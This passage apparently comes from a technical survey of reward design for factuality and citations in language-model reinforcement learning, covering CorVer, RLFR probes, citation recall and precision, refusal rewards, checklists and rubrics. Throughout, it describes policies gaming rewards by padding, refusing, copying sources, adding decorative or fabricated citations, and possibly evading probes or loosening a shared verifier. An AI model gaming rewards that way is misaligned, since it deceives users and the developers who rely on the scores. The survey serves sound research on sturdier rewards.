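For each sentence, a small model extracts triplets made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Philadelphia Flyers, won, Stanley Cup". CorVer keeps the first usable triplet, discards the relation and looks up the remaining words in an index. The count determines the sentence's reward:

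| Times the words occur together | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

A sentence with no usable pair also gets 0. The team checked 700 sentences by hand to see whether the counts predict correctness. Of those with a count of zero, 24% were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. CorVer therefore penalizes some true sentences and rewards some false ones.

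#### How the sentence reward enters training

The composite reward gives +2 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong answer or an abstention, and +1 for the right format, then subtracts a penalty for excess length. These parts apply to the whole answer, while each sentence's count affects only its own tokens.

The correctness reward is much larger. A fabricated sentence in a correct, well-formatted answer gets a total reward of 2.8, and a well-supported sentence in the same answer gets 3.1. If half the answers in the group are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both about 1.5, so the advantages are about +0.87 and +1.07. Training still reinforces the fabricated sentence, only slightly less than the supported one. FSPO, Li and Ng's method, would reverse the sign of the advantage for a sentence that contradicts the evidence. The counts have more influence when every answer in the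 group is correct, because the correctness reward then cancels out.

Even so, the counts improved accuracy. A three-billion-parameter Llama model answered 57.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly before training, 59.6% after training with only the correctness and format rewards, and 66.2% with CorVer. Across four models and five question sets, CorVer had the highest accuracy in 17 of 20 comparisons with four other factuality rewards. On two Qwen models, training with CorVer took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes, compared with just over 10 hours for FSPO. Fan and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

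The tests count an abstention as a wrong answer. This favors CorVer, which penalizes abstaining, over KnowRL, a competing reward that gives credit for appropriate abstention. After longer training with KnowRL, one policy abstained on 26,868 of 40,964 questions, which lowered its accuracy. A policy can therefore score higher on these tests without fabricating less.

A separate check of the reasoning supports this caution. On 1,000 questions, CorVer raised the share of supported facts in the Llama model's reasoning only from 83.7% to 85.0%. The number of supported facts rose from 1,292 to 1,443, but the number of unsupported ones did not fall, going from 251 to 255.

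#### What a count can't detect

Because CorVer discards the relation, "Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo" and "Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo" would get the same reward. It also doesn't check details outside the first triplet. In one answer, a sentence correctly stated that the Flyers beat the Buffalo Sabres in the 1975 final but gave the wrong game and date for the deciding match. It still received +0.1 because the Flyers and the Sabres often appear together.

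Two obvious repairs didn't work. Using the lowest count among all the triplets in a sentence reduced TriviaQA accuracy from 66.2% to 61.3%, and so did adding the relation to the search. Fan and colleagues suggest that checking secondary claims penalizes many true statements because Wikipedia contains too little about them.

Little-known history has the same thin coverage. A true statement about Hale might have only three matches and lose 0.1, while a false one might gain from pages that mention "Thomas", "Hale" and "Bristol" in connection with different people. In the PopQA tests, accuracy rose by an average of 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of subjects and 7.0 for the least popular. An entity graph is one way to record the specific relations between people, places and events that the count leaves out (see "Rewards for historical text").

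### RLFR: the model's internal features as the reward

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model's internal state can indicate that a claim is doubtful even when its answer sounds confident. The paper's method, RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), reads this state with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

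Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire first had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and label claims in answers by Gemma-3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter Google model. They then trained one probe to find the words that make up a checkable claim and another to predict whether Gemini would call the claim false. Once the probes are trained, fine-tuning requires no document search.

When the second probe flags a claim, the policy gets a separate prompt asking whether to keep, retract or correct it. For Hale's medal, a good retraction would be a statement that the award is uncertain. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, estimate whether a retraction or a correction resolves the error. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by the original model's ratings of readability and relevance. This reward therefore trains the policy mainly to repair false claims after a probe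 has found them.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucination, but this describes a whole system and not just the trained policy. The system flags claims as the model writes, samples 32 possible repairs for each and inserts the best one into the answer. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

- 10 percentage points come from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place.
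- 35 points come from inserting repairs into the text, which makes the model more careful in what it writes next.
- 13 points come from the repairs themselves.

The reduction was 31% when repairs were not inserted during writing. The original model achieved a similar reduction without reinforcement learning when it had the monitoring probes and inserted its own repairs. For someone who wants a model that fabricates less without extra machinery, the relevant reduction is 10%. The policy made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it didn't achieve this by writing less.

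Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps with probes cost about $3,800. The team estimates that using Gemini with web search, the judge the probes imitate, would have cost about $344,000.

With repairs inserted during writing, 85% of the claims that the monitoring probes flagged were false, but the probes caught only 56% of all false claims. Of those they caught, the policy corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. The system therefore resolved roughly a third of all false claims. Probes probably have the most trouble detecting errors that the model is confident about, which could include widespread historical myths.

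Training against a probe also risks teaching the policy to evade it. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues computed the rewards from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which the policy could influence only through the text it wrote. They found no sign that evasion had replaced real repairs, although they don't rule it out with longer training. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the test verdicts. The team also checked these by hand, but an error that Gemini makes consistently could appear in both.

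### Where verifiers go wrong

The false support rate, which *EAVer* (2026) defines as the share of unsupported claims that a verifier labels as supported, matters most for fabrication. The RLFR probes missed 44% of false claims, which is a comparable measure. CorVer's 19% is not comparable because it is the share of high-count sentences that were false.

A verifier that often accepts false claims encourages guessing. If it accepts every true claim and 44% of false ones, a claim with an even chance of being true passes 72% of the time. Adding that claim raises the expected reward if the rest of the answer scores below 0.72 on factual precision. Random mistakes of this kind make the reward noisy, but consistent ones are worse because the policy can learn which false claims pass.

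#### Missing or wrong evidence

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) follows the evidence for each claim from the document store to the final verdict. When evidence was easy to find, one search retrieved all of it for 226 of 228 claims. In a harder setting, 37 errors occurred because the evidence needed wasn't in the store, and another 28 because the search missed it. Only 20 errors occurred after the search had found everything.

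Names cause many search failures. *R2VC* (2026) proposes a list of error types that includes retrieving the page of a different person with the same name, missing a passage because it uses rare wording, and relying on outdated evidence. If another Thomas Hale had won a medal in 1851, his page could make the invented award appear supported. An old spelling of a surname could leave a true claim without support.

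A search can also fail throughout a training run without anyone noticing. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a reproducibility study, found this in KnowRL. KnowRL's factuality component looks up Wikipedia pages by title, but ordinary questions don't come with a title, so it provided no signal on free-form prompts. Monitoring the total reward may not reveal the failure, because other components can still raise it.

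#### Bad claim splitting

A verifier that checks a compound claim as a whole can accept it when the evidence supports only one part. For example, it might accept "Hale surveyed the Severn and won a medal" based on evidence of the survey alone. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) identifies this as a recurring error.

Splitting claims too finely causes different errors. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that accuracy falls when a verifier treats fragments as complete statements. Its system sorted parts of a claim into fixed slots such as who, what and when. Replacing these with short, self-contained claims recovered most of the lost accuracy on short inputs. Historical sentences often depend on qualifications that are easily lost in splitting, as when "Hale may have been born in 1812" becomes "Hale was born in 1812".

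#### Judges that accept plausible wording

Finding the evidence doesn't guarantee the right verdict. In the easier setting of *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the judge had the complete evidence in 56 of 62 errors, so better search would have prevented few of them.

Judges that rely on memory can accept a fabrication because it sounds ordinary. Fan and colleagues list three fabrications that GPT-4o-mini accepted: a wrong ZIP code for Ronkonkoma, New York, a role for Jennifer Coolidge in the film *Grown Ups*, and the claim that Ella Fitzgerald's mother was called Height Fitzgerald. All three had a co-occurrence count of zero. The team chose these examples to illustrate the advantage of counting, so the examples aren't evidence of how often such a judge errs.

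The risk grows when the policy and the verifier are the same model. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that an update meant to improve the writing can then raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient. To counter this, it keeps training the verifier on labeled examples and penalizes the verifier for approving items that should fail. Policy updates can't change a separate, frozen verifier, but the policy can still learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

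#### Cost

Developers accept many of these weaknesses because checking claims takes so much computation. Fan and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps, with three questions per step, 16 answers per question and five sentences per answer, require 24,000 sentence checks. Checking each claim in long biographies would take many more. *EAVer* notes that fixed pipelines often repeat searches for related claims. Its verifier groups related claims, searches only when it isn't confident and stores the evidence for reuse.

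Each shortcut has a drawback. For example, saved documents may not cover what the policy writes later, and a single verdict doesn't show which sentence is false. A narrower option is to check only whether the documents in the prompt support the answer, which removes the open-ended search (see "Rewards for citations and faithfulness to supplied documents").

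## Rewards for citations and faithfulness to supplied documents

When a model has its sources in the prompt, the verifier can check the response against those documents instead of searching the web for evidence. Rewards based on this check measure whether the response is faithful to the documents, not whether it is factually correct. Developers use them to reward citations that support the sentences they follow, penalize sentences that lack a citation, and reward refusing when the documents don't contain the answer.

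### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, set out the two formulas that later rewards build on:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their cited passages / all sentences

citation precision = citations that help to support their sentence / all citations

An NLI model classifies whether the passages cited for a sentence, taken together, support it. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported. A citation fails the precision test if its sentence is unsupported. It also fails if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages together do.

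Suppose a model has four documents about Thomas Hale, the imaginary surveyor from the last section: a birth register, a survey report, a printed map and an obituary. It writes three sentences:

- "Hale was born in Bristol in 1821." The model cites the register, which supports this.
- "He surveyed the River Severn and published a map of it in 1850." The model cites the report for the survey and the map for the publication, and the sentence needs both.
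- "He died in Gloucester." The model cites the map, but only the obituary mentions his death.

Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 67%. Three of the four citations help, so precision is 75%. The table shows what happens when the model changes the citation for the last sentence.

| Cited for the last sentence | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The map | 67% | 75% |
| Nothing | 67% | 100% |
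| The map and the obituary | 100% | 80% |
| The obituary | 100% | 100% |

Deleting the wrong citation gives perfect precision but leaves the sentence unsupported, so a reward needs both measures.

The precision test can also penalize good citations. If the obituary described both the survey and the map, citing it in the second sentence would make the other two citations fail, because each supports only half of the sentence. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives a similar case and recommends checking each claim in a sentence separately. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) redefines precision so that models can cite more fully.

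Recall has a different problem, because some sentences don't need a citation. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model for long research reports, has a judge decide whether each uncited claim needs one. Its citation reward is:

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited passages that exist

The claim score combines support and relevance. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights. The second term discourages invented passage numbers, but it also rewards citations to real passages that are unrelated to the claim. If every claim needs a citation, an answer with none gets 0, while the same answer with these misleading citations gets 0.4. Other parts of the training reward may offset this difference.

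### Separate rewards for sentences and citations

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) turned citation recall and precision into training rewards in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*. They started with Llama 2 7B, which rarely cited anything, and fine-tuned it on cited answers from ChatGPT. They then trained it with a recall reward of +0.2 for each supported sentence and −0.2 for each unsupported one, and a precision reward of the same amounts for good and bad citations. A third reward gave +0.2 for each expected piece of information in the answer and −0.2 for each missing one.

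With PPO, each reward came at the end of the sentence or citation it applied to. In the Hale example, the last sentence and its citation would each get −0.2, while the other sentences and citations would each get +0.2.

The best model combined PPO with rejection sampling, in which developers fine-tune the model on the best of several continuations it generates. On ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, citation recall rose from 49.7% to 60.9% and precision from 45.7% to 60.2%. Training with a single overall score for each answer reached 55.6% recall and 50.6% precision. The share of expected information in the best model's answers fell slightly, from 12.0% to 11.5%.

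On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, rewarding correctness alone led to much lower citation recall than using all three rewards together (49.5% against 77.7%), though the answers contained slightly more of the expected information (41.3% against 40.2%).

Selecting answers for their citations can likewise leave correctness unchanged. When Gao and colleagues sampled four ChatGPT answers to each ASQA question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, average recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, but correctness stayed at about 40%. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the results show that correctness and citation quality need separate rewards.

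### Learning to answer, then to refuse

In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) added a reward for refusing and trained models with GRPO in two stages.

The first stage used 300 questions that the supplied documents could answer. A statement earned 0.5 if it contained the expected answer word for word. A correct citation added 0.5 and an incorrect one subtracted 0.5, so a correct statement with an incorrect citation earned nothing. The model also earned points for following the required format, and answers in the wrong format lost their correctness and citation rewards.

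The second stage used 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable from the documents. The model earned an extra 0.5 for attempting an answerable question and between 0.85 and 1 for refusing an unanswerable one. Attempting an unanswerable question or refusing an answerable one earned nothing beyond the format points. The program recognized refusals by measuring how closely the text matched a stock apology. This is a surface reward, since a clear refusal in different words would earn nothing.

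The table shows results for the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that the team didn't use for training. The last three columns are F1 scores out of 100. The refusal score measures how well the model separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

| Training | Questions answered | Correctness | Refusal | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 40.3 | 43.7 | 42.7 |
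| First stage only | 99.4% | 36.7 | 25.9 | 50.8 |
| Second stage only | 80.8% | 38.9 | 45.6 | 49.0 |
| Both stages | 52.7% | 39.6 | 60.9 | 57.1 |

After the first stage alone, the model answered almost every question, as expected given that its training data for that stage contained no unanswerable ones. Using both stages improved refusals and citations but not correctness. On the three main test sets, the two-stage version beat the second stage alone in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset.

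The method worked less reliably on models that don't reason before answering. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1% to 4% of questions before training and all of them afterwards. Non-reasoning models generally did better after supervised fine-tuning and DPO on about 27,000 examples built with GPT-4. Adding GRPO after those steps helped on ELI5 but lowered scores on QAMPARI, where each answer is a list of names. Sim and colleagues suggest that the strict reward made the models list only the one or two names they were most confident about.

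#### Why the citation penalty affects refusals

Removing the penalty for bad citations raised the share of questions answered to nearly 100%. For Qwen3-8B, the refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 68.0 to 22.8, which is the score of a model that never refuses.

The reward values suggest a reason. Suppose a question has an even chance of being answerable and, if it is, the model will find the answer but cite it correctly only 40% of the time. Refusing earns about 0.5 on average. With the penalty, a correct statement earns an average of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, so answering earns 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.45. Without the penalty, the statement earns 0.7 and answering earns 0.6. The penalty can therefore make refusing the better choice, even though it never applies to an unanswerable question.

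The penalty mattered less for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3. Its non-reasoning version answered at least 98% of questions even with the penalty in place.

Some refusals also contradicted the model's own reasoning. When asked who had scored the most goals in world football, one model concluded in its reasoning that it was Josef Bican, with 805 goals, but then replied that it couldn't find an answer. Adding a reward for consistency between the reasoning and the final decision improved that consistency by 8% on average, but slightly lowered the overall score in five of six cases.

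### Rewarding grounding and refusal together

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mixed several kinds of question in one training run. For short questions without documents, a correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the chance of being right is above 10%.

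For long answers, the policy received a document of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens and a question about it. A judge split the answer into claims and checked them against the document. Leaving aside a small penalty for garbled text, the reward was:

reward = 1 if the document supports every claim, otherwise 0, minus 0.2 × thinness

Thinness is 1 for a bare answer, 0.5 for one with some added detail and 0 for a rich one. The team also trained on long questions where only the judge could see the documents.

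On FACTS Grounding, a test of faithfulness to a supplied document, the trained models made far fewer unsupported claims:

| Model | Answers with every claim supported | Claims supported | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 35.0% → 79.4% | 85.2% → 94.0% | 14.2 → 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 |

After training, MiMo's average answer had about two fewer unsupported claims but also about seven fewer supported ones. By contrast, training with the binary retrieval-augmented reward described in the last section removed unsupported claims from biographies with almost no loss of correct ones. Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which may have made it easier for their models to drop correct material.

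The thinness penalty was also too small to preserve detail. With a 5% risk per claim, as in the last section's example, an answer with 14 claims earns 0.49 on average. An answer with five claims earns 0.57, even if it loses the full 0.2 for thinness.

The trained model also refused questions where the team hadn't rewarded refusals. On biographies written from memory, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no false claims rose from 5.0% to 44.2%. But the test counts an answer with no claims as correct, and human reviewers found that the trained model refused about 30% of the questions. Refusals could therefore account for most of the gain. The judge that supplied the training rewards also scored the FACTS Grounding test, so some of the improvement there may be specific to that judge.

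### GenProve: citations and similarity to a reference

When a citation points to a whole document, the reader still has to find the relevant passage. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to cite the exact source sentences behind each sentence it wrote and to label how it used them, as quotation, compression (summarizing) or inference (drawing a conclusion).

After supervised fine-tuning, they applied GRPO with a composite reward that mixes a surface term with a grounding term:

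reward = α × similarity + β × provenance

To compute similarity, the program uses embeddings to pair each sentence in the answer with the closest sentence in a reference answer. It scores each pair with ROUGE-L, or 0 if the embeddings are too far apart, and averages the scores.

To compute provenance, the program matches each reference sentence to the closest sentence in the answer. It calculates an F1 score from the source sentences and labels attached to each pair, again giving 0 if the paired sentences are too different. It then averages the scores over all the reference sentences, so an answer that leaves one out scores lower.

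The provenance term checks whether the model cites the same source sentences as the reference, but not whether those sentences support what the model wrote. Suppose the reference is "Hale was born in Bristol in 1821" and the model changes the year to 1812. If the citation and label match the reference, provenance is 1 and similarity is 6/7, or 0.86. With the same citation and label, the correct paraphrase "Hale, a Bristol man, was born in 1821" also has a provenance of 1, but its similarity is 0.67, so it earns a lower reward than the sentence with the wrong year.

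Wei and colleagues also trained with each term removed. In the table, BLEU measures overlap with the reference answer, and a language model gave the quality ratings.

| Training | BLEU | Provenance F1 | Quality rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 41.8 | 50.5 | 2.62 |
| GRPO, similarity only | 11.9 | 24.7 | 2.20 |
| GRPO, provenance only | 24.6 | 60.3 | 2.71 |
| GRPO, both | 42.2 | 51.2 | 3.14 |

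The combined reward gave the highest quality rating but hardly improved the provenance score, which supervised fine-tuning had already raised from 32.5 to 50.5. Rewarding provenance alone gave the most accurate citations but moved the wording far from the reference.

Surprisingly, a reward based on overlap with the reference reduced BLEU. Similarity is averaged over only the sentences the model writes, which may explain this. One sentence that closely matches the reference can score as well as a complete answer, but BLEU and provenance both penalize the missing sentences.

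GenProve had a higher provenance F1 than all 14 models in the comparison, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it was trained on the same dataset, while the others were only prompted, so this doesn't show that it would do better on other datasets. Most models did best on quotations and much worse on inferences. This is an important weakness for history, because explaining why a town surrendered usually takes more than quoting a sentence.

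### Rewarding citations that exist

A much simpler reward checks only whether a cited work is real. For a Stanford course project, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, which had no documents and had to cite medical papers from memory. A program looked up each reference in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two large indexes of scholarly work. The reward was:

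reward = (real references − 2 × unconfirmed references) / all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

An answer with no references received a reward of −1. After GRPO training on questions about COVID-19, the share of references that the program couldn't confirm fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the share of answers with only fabricated references fell from 39% to 28%. The number of references per answer barely changed.

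This small student experiment used one training run per setup and 40 test questions. Goyal reports the best of several checkpoints, chosen by its results on those same questions, although the others also beat the untrained model. An untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters did better still, at 68.5%.

The share of references with a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, also fell from 54% to 14%. The program had rejected many references because the DOI belonged to a different paper, so leaving out the DOI could make a reference pass. Some of the improvement may therefore come from omitting wrong DOIs rather than recalling more real papers.

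The penalty of −1 for citing nothing was also too weak for a model this unreliable. If v is the share of real references, the main term is v − 2(1 − v), or 3v − 2, which is above −1 only when v is more than one third. The trained model's reward still averaged −1.31, so it would have scored higher by citing nothing. It didn't learn to do so, perhaps because it rarely wrote an answer without references for GRPO to reinforce.

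Even a real reference may be irrelevant to the claim. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a paper on that subject, but the trained model cited better-known cannabidiol research on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Similarly, a model could attach a genuine history of the Great Exhibition to the claim that Hale won a medal there, and the lookup would accept it. The verifier has to read the cited work to check whether it supports the claim.

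### Copying and decorative citations

A model can easily pass a check for citation support by copying its source. Gao and colleagues tested one answer that consisted of the top search result with a citation to itself, and another that used only the first two sentences of that result. Both had almost perfect citation scores. Their benchmark detected the first because it was unnaturally long and the second because it left out much of the answer. A reward based only on citation recall and precision would not penalize either problem.

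Training can encourage copying in less extreme forms. In Huang and colleagues' study, answers became more extractive, meaning they stayed closer to the wording of the passages. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the instructions for the judge's highest grade describe the statement and the source as "almost identical", which could disadvantage a sound paraphrase.

A citation can make a sentence look supported even when the cited passage doesn't support it. Huang and colleagues read 30 answers from their best model and found that 32% of the citation errors were redundant citations. In some of these cases, none of the passages was relevant, so the model answered from memory and cited them anyway. The model misread the passages in 63% of the errors, and in the remaining 5% it cited the wrong passage for a correct statement.

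*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether asking for citations encourages models to invent them. Twelve open models answered 900 questions without supplied documents. Asking fine-tuned models for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation from 34% to 74%. For models without fine-tuning, which rarely cited anything, the share fell from 9% to 1%. Asking the fine-tuned models for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

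Naboulsi also trained a preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the fine-tuned models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A reward of this kind would favor decorative citations, but Naboulsi didn't train a policy on it. Naboulsi acknowledges that the fine-tuned models may simply have been following the instruction to cite.

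One way to discourage citation stuffing is to limit the number of citations. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, penalizes more than 3.5 citations per source. A review with four sources can therefore contain up to 14 citations without penalty. The limit doesn't prevent a single irrelevant citation, so the reward also includes a separate check on grounding.

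### Repeating a source's error

Even a perfect verifier can reward a false statement if the source is wrong. Suppose the only supplied document is the school handout that misdates the Great Fire of London to 1665. An answer that repeats this date and cites the handout has 100% citation recall and precision, while one that gives the correct year, 1666, with the same citation scores 0 on both. If both answers appeared in the same GRPO group, training would reinforce the wrong date.

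Adding a second document with the correct date would help only partly. An answer could give either year and pass by citing the matching document, and an answer that explained the disagreement would score no higher than one that gave 1665 without mentioning it. The same problem is harder to notice when all the surviving documents come from one side of a conflict (see "Rewards for historical text").

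## Combining grounding with detail, relevance and writing quality

A policy can raise a grounding reward without writing a better answer. Policies in the last two sections did this by shortening their answers, refusing questions or adding true but less relevant statements. Chen and colleagues saw a clear case of such padding in early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When they asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise, but almost none of it was about Wildes. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article and still score very well on precision and detail.

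The same policy, asked about an obscure siege, could write one sentence on the siege and three paragraphs on medieval warfare. The binary retrieval-augmented reward discourages such padding but gives refusals the full reward. Developers therefore combine a grounding score with others, and the results depend on which scores they add and how they combine them.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues used a composite reward with three terms:

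reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first term is close to factual precision. The second term rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

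The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favors longer answers. One correct claim earns 0.5, ten correct claims earn 0.91 and fifty earn 0.98, while a refusal with no claims earns 0. The logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before, so going from 10 to 20 supported claims adds about as much as going from 20 to 40.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the most precise of its own answers, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 prompts. Running VeriScore's steps in parallel cut its time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. The untrained Llama model judged relevance during training and was the baseline for the final win rates, which GPT-4o measured. The table shows averages over six sets of factual prompts.

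| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

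The two rewards without a relevance term produced the highest precision and the lowest win rates. Adding a detail term to the precision reward raised both precision and detail because the model included more general statements, which are easy to get right but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points.

The weights help explain the last two rows. With μ at 0.1, winning the relevance comparison adds 0.1 to the reward. When λ is also 0.1, an answer that loses the comparison can make up for it with about 2.7 times as many supported claims. When λ is 0.01, it would need about 22,000 times as many, so padding can't make up for irrelevance.

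Chen and colleagues chose the model with a 54.4% win rate as their main model, and its reward has no detail term. Its answers made fewer claims than the untrained model's (39.8, down from 45.6) but contained 23% more supported claims, so the model had replaced false claims with true ones. A DPO baseline trained on precision alone reached 67.8% precision, nearly the same as the main model's, but won only 37.8% of its comparisons.

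The main model's win rate varied between sets of prompts. It won 65.2% of comparisons on one set and 59.8% on biographies, but between 47.1% and 52.8% on the other four. No people checked the answers, which Chen and colleagues say would have been too expensive at an estimated $4 each. They ran VeriScore with different models in training and testing, but a weakness in VeriScore's procedure could affect both.

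### A checklist of what the model knows

A relevance judge gives a single verdict and doesn't identify what an answer left out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, added a checklist of facts for each question. To build it from the model's own knowledge, they had the untrained model write eight answers to each question and used a verifier to check the claims against Wikipedia. They then removed duplicates and minor points from the supported claims, which left about 11 facts per question for a 14-billion-parameter model.

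During training, a smaller verifier marks each fact on the list as correct, contradicted or missing in the policy's answer:

checklist recall = correct / (correct + contradicted + missing)

checklist precision = correct / (correct + contradicted)

Suppose the checklist for Thomas Hale, the imaginary surveyor, has five facts. An answer that gets three right, contradicts one and omits one has a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.75. Adding a false claim that Hale won a medal changes neither score, because the medal isn't on the list. The reward therefore includes a truthfulness model, which estimates whether each claim is true, without looking anything up. Li and colleagues call the combination of checklist and truthfulness scores dual-fact alignment.

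The full reward is:

reward = κ × recall + γ × precision + μ × truthfulness + 0.1 × preference + length penalty + format penalty

The preference score comes from a small general reward model and is meant to keep the text readable. The length penalty starts at 850 tokens and reaches −1 at 2,048. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B with different values of the three main weights. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and recall on it is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 100%. The win rates are against the untrained model on two other question sets, LongFact and the harder Factory.

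| Main terms (κ, γ, μ) | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 66.1% | 43.5% | – | – |
| Checklist only (⅓, ⅔, 0) | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Both (¼, ¼, ½) | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only (0, 0, 1) | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone made the model more precise but much less informative, while rewarding the checklist alone made it slightly less precise than before. Combining the two rewards improved both precision and informativeness. Win rates did not follow precision, even though GPT-4.1 was instructed to consider both factuality and comprehensiveness. On Factory, the checklist-only model had the highest win rate and a precision of 26.6%, while the truthfulness-only model had the lowest win rate and a precision of 49.2%.

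Win rates near 95% are also less impressive than they look. The opponent was a pretrained model that had received only ten examples, and answers grew from about 100 tokens to 700 during training. A comparison that starts from a fine-tuned reasoning model is more useful:

| Reward for the fine-tuned model | FActScore | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 57.6% | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 70.3% |
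| Dual-fact reward | 55.7% | 79.3% |

Simply counting claims recovered most of the lost win rate, and the checklist improved on this with somewhat higher precision. After about 20 hours of preparation, the checklist rewards took 127 seconds per training step to compute, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

Li and colleagues didn't test how much the preference score contributed to readability. They added it because this training started from a pretrained model, for which they considered a KL penalty unsuitable. When they trained an instruction-tuned model instead, they dropped the preference score and relied on the KL penalty, and the model still won 97.6% of the LongFact comparisons. Samuel and colleagues' Norwegian experiments also suggest that a fluent starting model may not need a separate reward for fluency.

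The method's main limitation for obscure history is that the checklist contains only facts the untrained model already produces. The truthfulness model has a related gap because Li and colleagues trained it on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted, leaving out those for which Wikipedia had too little information. For the 14-billion-parameter model, almost a third of the claims from Wikipedia-based questions were left out. Hale's medal would be among the omitted claims, so the training data would contain few examples of that kind of fabrication.

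### Rubrics and the pressure to fill them

A rubric is a checklist of what a good answer to one specific question must contain. Unlike the dual-fact checklist, it can list information the policy doesn't have. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to draft rubrics and a third model to merge them. Each rubric has up to 25 points, some required and others optional.

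The coverage score, C, is 0.8 times the share of required points covered. Once an answer covers all of them, the optional points can add at most another 0.2. With five required points, an answer that covers four gets 0.64. One that covers all five and half of the optional points gets 0.9.

The grounding score, G, is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues compared five rewards:

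- Grounding only: G
- Grounding with proxies: G + 0.1 × log(1 + F) + 0.1 × W, adapted from Chen and colleagues, with F counting supported sentences
- Grounding and rubric: 0.5G + 0.5C
- Grounding, rubric and relevance: 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W
- Rubric only: C

They trained Qwen3-4B and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with documents. They also tested two kinds of task outside the training data. CL-bench uses task-specific checklists, and the creative-writing score is a win rate against a fixed model. Each cell lists Qwen's percentage first and the distilled Llama model's second.

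| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Rubric coverage | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
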